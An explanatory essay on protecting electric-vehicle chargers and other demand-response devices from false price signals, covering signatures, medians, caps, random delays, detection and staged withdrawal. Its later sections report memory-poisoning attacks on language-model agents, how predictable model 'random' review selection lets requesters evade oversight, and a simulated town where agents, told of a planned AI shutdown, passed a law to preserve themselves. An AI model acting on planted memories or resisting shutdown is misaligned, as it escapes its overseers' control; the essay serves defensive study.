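A signature exposes a price that someone altered in transit, and a signed validity period exposes an outdated one. Neither helps if the false value comes from the real publisher, as it did when hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013.

OpenADR is an open standard for demand-response messages. In version 2.0, the utility's server and the customer's device each present a digital certificate and then encrypt the connection. An optional higher level of security adds a signature to the message itself. Version 3 also encrypts the connection, and a device needs an access token to read or send data.

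When an aggregator passes prices on, a secure connection from the publisher protects them only as far as the aggregator's server. An intruder there could change a price before it goes out over another secure connection. The publisher's signature on the price would expose the change, provided that each charger checks it.

A defender also has to decide what a charger does after rejecting a message. If a supplier's certificate expired and a million chargers rejected the next price, switching them all to the same default would synchronize them. In Great Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a charge point to remain capable of charging a car when it loses its network connection. Most charge points must also come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks of 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m., though the owner can change or remove them. If a maker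 set every default to begin at 10 p.m., a failed price feed could cause all its chargers to start at that time. Giving chargers different default hours would avoid this.

### Cross-checks and the median

Suppose a charger reads five forecasts of this evening's electricity price: 50, 51, 52, 5 and 5 dollars a megawatt-hour. The average is 32.6, which matches none of them. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is 50. Two false readings out of five can move the median as far as the lowest or highest of the other three, but no further.

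Now suppose three of the five services copy one false source, so the readings are 5, 5, 5, 50 and 52. The median is 5, and the charger discards the two genuine forecasts as outliers. If the charger had information about the copying, it could count the three copies as one source, which would leave readings of 5, 50 and 52, with a median of 50.

Copying also weakens the check when nobody is attacking. Suppose each original source has a 10% chance of being badly wrong, and all the errors are in the same direction.

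| What the charger reads | Chance that the median is badly wrong |
|---|---|
| One source | 10% |
| Five independent sources | 0.9% |
| Five feeds, three of them copies of one source | 10% |
| The same five feeds, with the copies counted once | 2.8% |

If three of the five feeds copy the same source, the median is wrong exactly when that source is wrong, so reading all five protects the charger no better than reading that source alone. A defender can look for copies in the feeds' past data. Two feeds probably share a source if they made the same mistake on the same day, or if one always changes shortly after the other, as Google Maps did with accidents reported on Waze.

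A retail price has no second source, so a charger can compare it only with related quantities such as the wholesale price. Cross-checks also don't make agents behave less alike. If a million chargers take the median of the same five forecasts, they will still act together whenever the median is wrong.

### Plausibility limits

A charger could refuse to act on any price below 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, or it could treat every lower price as 10 cents. Without either rule, a false price of 3 cents starts all 1,000 chargers whose price thresholds are spread evenly between 5 and 25 cents. If they treat it as 10 cents, 750 start. If they reject it, the result depends on what they do next, and they may all do the same thing.

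If agents replace an extreme value with the nearest ordinary one instead of rejecting it, they still respond partly when the extreme is real. For example, wholesale electricity prices in Europe sometimes fall below zero when there is more wind and solar power than customers can use. Chargers that rejected those prices would stop responding when extra demand is most useful.

A limit on individual values can't detect a false pattern. In Kortmann and Cramer's factory study, the costliest forecasts reversed the day's pattern of high and low prices, but each hourly price could still look normal. A program could compare the shape of the day's prices with recent days or with the forecast for wind and solar power. Limits on how fast a value may change can miss an attacker who moves it slowly. Acharya and colleagues' simulated attacker took at least 65 events to shift a utility's estimate by 5%.

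### Caps on how far and how fast agents respond

The false price on the invented grid started 500,000 extra chargers at 7 kW each, adding 3.5 GW to a grid with 1.5 GW of fast reserve. If a price signal could raise a charger's power to no more than 2 kW for the first half-hour, the same chargers would add only 1 GW. Each car would then be 2.5 kWh behind, but it could make that up in about 21 minutes of normal charging, a delay that few drivers who plug in overnight would notice.

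The cap has to be inside the charger, because an intruder who can send false prices from the aggregator's server may also be able to raise a cap that is set there. The cap also needs revising as the number of chargers grows, because two million chargers under the same rule would add 2 GW.

Aggregators could also cap their combined response, but they need to agree on the total. Ten companies that each stay within 350 MW can still add 3.5 GW if they all read the same feed. Only the grid operator is likely to know the sum of their limits.

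A cap on total demand can keep the load within limits and still leave it unstable. Nazir and Hiskens tested this with their 1,000 simulated air conditioners on one power line. They made the starting price alternate between $14 and $24 a megawatt-hour. Each time it fell to $14, every air conditioner tried to run, and the market raised the price until demand was within the line's limit. Demand then rose and fell rapidly while staying under the limit, as one group of rooms cooled and another took its place. The line was never overloaded, but equipment that has to follow such swings may wear out sooner, and a defender who watched only for overloads would miss the swings.

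### Random start delays

Spreading the 500,000 starts evenly over 30 minutes limits the rise in load to about 117 MW a minute, but the total still reaches 3.5 GW. The delay gives the operator time to notice that something is wrong.

The next table shows how much time different delays provide. The third column is the time before the 1.5 GW of reserve runs out, assuming no slower power stations come on. The last column shows how much of a two-hour event a device misses on average by starting late when the signal is true.

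| Longest delay | Rise in load | Time until the reserve runs out | Part of a true event missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 GW at once | None | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 350 MW a minute | 4.3 minutes | 4% |
| 30 minutes | 117 MW a minute | 12.9 minutes | 13% |
| 60 minutes | 58 MW a minute | 25.7 minutes | 25% |

A delay does little for the transformer on the street of 100 homes, which still ends up 170 kW over its limit.

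Britain requires delays by law. The rules cover charge points sold for private use at home or at work, according to the government's guidance for sellers, *Regulations*. Under the Smart Charge Points Regulations, as made in 2021, a charge point must by default wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. It must draw a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. It must also allow delays of up to 1,800 seconds. On the invented grid, the default would limit the rise to 350 MW a minute, and a maximum delay of 1,800 seconds would limit it to 117 MW a minute.

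The delay doesn't apply if the owner or user overrides it, if something else has already added an equivalent random delay, or if the charge point is providing what the regulations call "response DSR services", a type of demand-side response. The last exception makes sense for any service that has to act within seconds, but it leaves the fastest devices without this protection.

The regulations also require the maximum delay to be remotely adjustable. An operator could lengthen delays on a difficult evening, but an intruder with access to the same channel could shorten them, so a defender should protect the delay setting at least as carefully as the price. A minimum that only a person at the charger could lower would be safer still.

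A utility can request randomly delayed start times for a particular OpenADR event by including a randomization window. This protection is not enough on its own, because whoever sends a false event can leave the window out.

A delay rule for chargers alone would not cover other appliances that respond to the same price, such as heat pumps, or the companies that control them. The UK's Energy Act 2023 gave ministers powers to regulate energy smart appliances and to license load controllers, companies that adjust customers' electricity use remotely.

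### Why trusted code should supply the randomness

A random delay spreads agents out only if each one draws its own number. If a million chargers seed their random number generators from the clock when they switch on, they could all draw the same delay after a power cut, because they all switched on in the same second. Storing a different secret number in each charger at the factory, for it to include in the seed, would keep their delays different.

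Language models are a poor source of randomness even when the prompt asks for it. When Ezaki and colleagues gave groups of four agents a shared identifier and told them to choose independently, the agents in most groups still all made the same choice. But when each agent received its own random number, the models used it reliably. Three models took part in the group task exactly when that number was below the target of 1/3, in all 768 answers. The program that runs the agents can therefore draw the number and put it in the prompt. It could also apply the delay itself after the model has decided to act, so the model would not need to follow a number. Ezaki and colleagues mention random selection in ordinary code as an option but did not test it.

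The same weakness affects spot checks, which a defender might use to find false messages. Ezaki and colleagues asked four models to randomly select about 1% of customer requests for review by a person. In one test, GPT-6 Sol selected 17 of 1,008 requests, all of them among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this rule and could choose an identifier could avoid review. When the instructions told the models not to use the identifier or any other part of the request, the models selected nothing.

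Supplying a random number largely solved the problem here too. Each model followed the number on at least 1,004 of 1,008 requests. Only six of the numbers meant a review was due, so the test gives little evidence of how reliably a model would carry out rare selections over months. The number also has to be new for each decision and hidden from whoever sends the requests.

### Varied decision rules

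Varied price thresholds work best together with a plausibility limit, which keeps the price inside the range where the thresholds differ.

The effect of variety among devices also depends on which settings vary. Nazir and Hiskens cite earlier work in which differences between devices damped the swings when a company controlled the devices directly. In their own market simulation, different target temperatures didn't help, and they list similar bidding rules among the causes of synchronization. A population with several distinct groups can still swing because each group can synchronize separately, which produced fast, irregular changes in the total load in one of their simulations.

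Small price changes can also cause large swings in demand. When the price moved between $20 and $30 a megawatt-hour, total demand fluctuated sharply because many bids were close to the current price, and a small change put them all above or below it. A defender can look for such clusters in the bids or thresholds. If 40% of chargers have a threshold between 14 and 16 cents, a believable false price of 13 cents will start nearly all of them, even if the other chargers' thresholds vary widely.

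For agents built on language models, adding a second model family can't remove the part of their response that comes from the shared feed.

### Local measurements that override a remote signal

Agents can use physical measurements to stop a response to a false price. Suppose the false price has put 4.2 GW of chargers on the invented grid, and each charger stops at its own frequency threshold, with the thresholds spread evenly between 49.9 and 49.5 Hz. As the frequency falls to about 49.57 Hz, enough chargers stop to remove the whole 3.5 GW jump. If they react almost instantly, the frequency never gets near 49 Hz, where the relays would start disconnecting other customers.

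The even spread is essential because if all the chargers stopped at 49.8 Hz, the grid would lose 4.2 GW of demand at once. Germany's 50.2 Hz rule for solar power had the same flaw, but with generation instead of demand. The chargers should also restart at different times, for the same reason. In this case, a random delay of ten minutes before stopping would do harm, because the protection has to act within a second or two.

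Frequency is less informative when the load rises slowly. If the chargers switch on gradually over 30 minutes, slower power stations may keep the frequency normal while the street's transformer overloads. The voltage at the socket is a better guide to a local problem, since it usually falls as nearby wires carry more current. But it falls furthest at the end of a long line, so homes there would have to wait to charge more often than those near the substation. A utility could compensate by setting lower voltage thresholds for the homes at the end of the line.

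The owner can also act as a local check. The British regulations require that owners be able to override demand-response services, unless this would create a risk to health or safety. Many owners will be asleep when a night-time price arrives, so the override protects individuals better than it protects the grid. An agent that trades on headlines has no local measurement like the one a device can take at its socket. The closest equivalents are limits on the agent's own position, which apply regardless of the news.

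### Detecting a false signal

A defender can monitor the feed, the agents' combined behaviour, or both. To monitor the feed, the defender compares what the publisher sent with what a few test devices received, and checks the published value against actual conditions. To monitor behaviour, the defender predicts how much load the published price should produce and compares that with the actual load.

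Each method detects a kind of false price that the other misses. If someone alters the price after publication, the publisher's archive still shows a normal price of 30 cents, but far more chargers start than that price can explain. If the publisher itself issues a false price of 3 cents, the chargers respond as predicted, and only comparing the price with grid conditions reveals the problem.

| Archived price | State of the grid | Chargers running | Likely explanation |
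|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | Normal | 60% | Altered prices on the way, or hacked chargers |
| 3 cents | Short of power | 60% | False data at the publisher or further upstream |
| 3 cents | Large surplus of wind power | 60% | A justified common response |

The chargers behave identically in all three cases, so their behaviour alone can't distinguish an attack from a sensible reaction to cheap power. Even the full comparison can't distinguish a malicious false price from an honest mistake. The operator needs to limit the load either way and can leave that question for the investigation.

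Speed is the harder requirement. With a ten-minute delay, the reserve on the invented grid lasts just over four minutes, so half-hourly meter readings would arrive too late. The British regulations help because they require that a charge point be able to measure its power every second and report it over a network. Its readings must be accurate to within 10%, and the errors must not be systematic, meaning consistent or predictable because of the charger's design or manufacture. Random errors largely cancel when an aggregator adds up readings from 500,000 chargers, but if every charger read 10% too low, the aggregator would underestimate a 3.5 GW rise by 350 MW.

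Someone could also falsify the chargers' reports. A meter at the substation measures the same load separately, so a defender can compare the two totals.

False alarms limit how drastic the response to an alarm should be. Suppose genuine price drops cause a large common response on 50 evenings a year, an attack happens once in ten years, and the alarm catches every attack but also goes off on 10% of the genuine evenings. It will then go off about five times a year for genuine responses and 0.1 times a year for attacks, so only about 2% of alarms will indicate an attack. An operator who cancelled the price at every alarm would nearly always be cancelling a genuine price. A better first step is one that is reversible and causes little disruption, such as asking devices that haven't yet acted to wait a few minutes while someone checks.

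### Withdrawing the signal without a second rush

The operator may discover the false price after all 500,000 chargers have started and slower power stations have come on to supply them. If the correct price then reaches every charger at once and they all stop, the correction would do as much damage as the attack might have done, because the grid would lose 3.5 GW of demand, 2 GW more than it can absorb.

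A false high price can cause an even larger surge in demand when it ends. At first it switches off only the 10% of chargers that were running, or 0.7 GW, but cars keep arriving home and plugging in. If 40% of all chargers have a car waiting when the true price returns four hours later, 2.8 GW starts at once, four times the original change. The air conditioners that Nazir and Hiskens studied built up a similar surge during hours of high prices. In Acharya and colleagues' microgrid simulation, the end of a false event disturbed the frequency about as much as its beginning.

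To withdraw a false signal more safely, the operator first tells devices to hold their current behavior, which stops the response from growing. This message causes no sudden change, so it is fairly safe to send even before anyone has confirmed the attack. The operator then returns the devices to normal in groups, waiting after each group until the grid has adjusted.

On the invented grid, the operator could stop the chargers in seven groups of 0.5 GW, one every 15 minutes. The last group would stop after 90 minutes and the average group after 45, so the chargers would use 2,625 megawatt-hours in that time. If the true price is 30 cents a kilowatt-hour and the drivers expected 3 cents, the difference is about $709,000, or $1.42 per driver. That is little compared with the cost of a blackout, but the contract should specify in advance who pays it, because an aggregator that expects to pay all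 of it has a reason to withdraw the signal too fast.

Staging isn't always possible. If an overload is already damaging equipment, the operator has to remove the excess at once and can stage only the rest. If all the chargers start within seconds, the relays will act before the operator can. Early detection can make staging unnecessary. With a 30-minute delay and detection after ten minutes, only 1.17 GW has started, so even an immediate correction stays within the reserve.

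The random delay in the British regulations also applies when the charging rate would decrease, so it would spread the return over up to ten minutes. That is a useful fallback if an operator sends a correction to everyone by mistake. An expiry time on each price limits how long a false value lasts, but it should have a varied delay too, or every charger will stop using the price at the same moment.

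### Removing what agents have stored

Correcting the feed doesn't correct the data agents have saved from it. Even a simple controller can have this problem. Suppose a charger starts when the price is below its average over the past 24 hours. The true price has been 30 cents all day, but for six of those hours the charger received a false price of 3 cents, so its average is now 23.25 cents. If the true price drops to 25 cents, the charger won't start because that is above its stored average, even though the feed is accurate again. The operator has to replace the six stored prices as well as the current one.

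Agents built on language models save text, which is harder to correct. *MemSecBench* (2026), a set of tests for attacks on agents' memories, tracks false content from when an agent saves it through its later use and removal. In one example, a temporary instruction becomes a permanent rule because the saved version omits the time limit. Similarly, an agent could save "electricity costs 3 cents this evening" as "evening electricity costs 3 cents". Every combination of agent software and language model tested was vulnerable to at least one memory attack.

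An experiment by Emergence AI, an American company, shows how long the effect can last. Inc. Russia reported that the company set up eight simulated towns with ten agents each. Seven towns each used a single language model and one used a mixture. The agents earned a digital currency, voted, built tools and kept memories, and most of the towns ran for 16 days. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, calls the experiment Emergence World 2 and counts seven towns instead of eight.

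Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers attacked the towns in three waves. The agents first received a link to a malicious page from an unknown sender, then a similar message that appeared to come from another resident, and finally a message with malicious instructions in its text. One town had already shut down because its agents ran out of energy. In the other seven, agents recognized the threat and warned each other, but some kept interacting with the content, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again.

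Techno-Science's *These AI agents spot the trap… then fall into it anyway* points out that someone inspecting the system right after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over. It also shows that an agent can identify a message as dangerous and still act on it, so a defender should test what agents do as well as whether they can spot a false message.

The incident on the tenth day was closer to a false shared feed. All the agents simultaneously saw a forged memo from the town's administrator, which claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world. According to Inc. Russia, no town checked the claim before starting to act. Within 78 minutes, the town that used Gemini passed a law to preserve its legacy, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional changes, including one that abolished its central bank.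 In the DeepSeek town, some agents investigated and published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to publish a correction.

The experiment is better evidence that these failures can happen than of how often they do. Each single-model town ran only once, so differences between models could be due to chance, and Techno-Science notes that the researchers designed the environment to expose weaknesses. The test was also meant to study how the agents interact. *Emergence World* (2026), an earlier paper on the same platform, describes the platform as a way to study whether one agent resists an attack, whether the attack spreads through a population, and how the population recovers. The platform logs every observable event, and real populations of agents seldom have such a log.

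Routine memory management doesn't reliably remove false memories from an agent. *Zombie Agents* (2026) tested an attack that plants instructions in an agent's long-term memory and found that they often remained after common steps such as cutting off old text, summarizing it or ranking it by relevance. The compromised agent could still appear useful on normal tasks. The paper recommends recording where each memory came from, keeping untrusted data separate from instructions, and checking any tool use that a memory has influenced.

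A record of origins also makes a targeted clean-up possible. Suppose one agent saves a false price, includes it in a weekly summary of 200 messages, and sends a second agent a charging plan based on that summary. Deleting the saved price doesn't correct the summary or the plan. If each item lists the items it came from, a program can find all three, rebuild the summary from the other 199 messages, and ask the second agent to plan again. Without the record, the defender must either leave some false data in place or erase a lot of accurate data.

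Hiding suspicious memories is a weaker alternative. *Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) tested a system that scores memories and retrieves only the most valuable ones, in 100 long scenarios with 1,118 memories, 409 of them deliberately false or malicious. After removing the component that manages how long memories last, the researchers concluded that reducing an agent's immediate exposure to malicious memories wasn't enough while those memories remained available. Retrieving whole branches of related memories also brought some bad ones back. The complete system did best but finished only 57.5% of its tasks. However, more than a third of its memories were bad, probably far more than most agents would have.

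If a program learns from past responses, like the one that sets payments in Acharya and colleagues' study, the false data will have affected its estimates. Its owner can restore a copy saved before the attack and retrain it on corrected records. This requires knowing when the attack began, which is hard to determine if the attack was slow.

### The price of caution when the signal is true

Most of these defences delay devices' responses or make them less uniform, so they also reduce the value of demand response when the signal is true. In markets, a rule that slowed or scattered trades would probably weaken the stabilizing effect that Ross and colleagues found when the shared signal was accurate.

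Suppose the full response to a true signal saves $200,000 per event, or $10 million a year over 50 events. By the figures in the delay table, a 30-minute delay gives up about $1.25 million of this each year and a ten-minute delay about $0.42 million. If a false signal that led to load shedding would cost $100 million and has a 1% chance of happening in a year, the expected annual loss is $1 million. The ten-minute delay would then be worthwhile if it prevented the damage at least 42% of the time, but the 30-minute delay would cost more than it could save. With a 2% chance, both could be worthwhile. The result depends on this probability, which is the figure for which a defender has the least evidence.

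Under a mixed rule, 30% of the chargers act at once and the rest wait for a random time of up to 30 minutes. When the price is true, the chargers miss an average of 9% of a two-hour event instead of 13%. A false price causes an immediate jump of 1.05 GW, which the reserve can cover, followed by a rise of about 82 MW a minute. This leaves less time to react, because the remaining 0.45 GW of reserve lasts about five and a half minutes instead of almost 13.

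Genuine emergency signals are the hardest to protect. After a power station fails, the operator may need a large group of devices to stop within seconds. Like a false signal, that request is sudden, extreme and meant for everyone, so a delay or a plausibility limit could block the response that prevents a blackout. The operator can allow fast action only for a limited group of devices with stronger authentication and a local frequency check, and keep delays on for all the others. On the invented grid, if the fast group could never change the load by more than 1.5 GW in either direction, the grid could absorb the effect of a false emergency message, provided the reserve is intact at the time and doesn't depend on the same devices.
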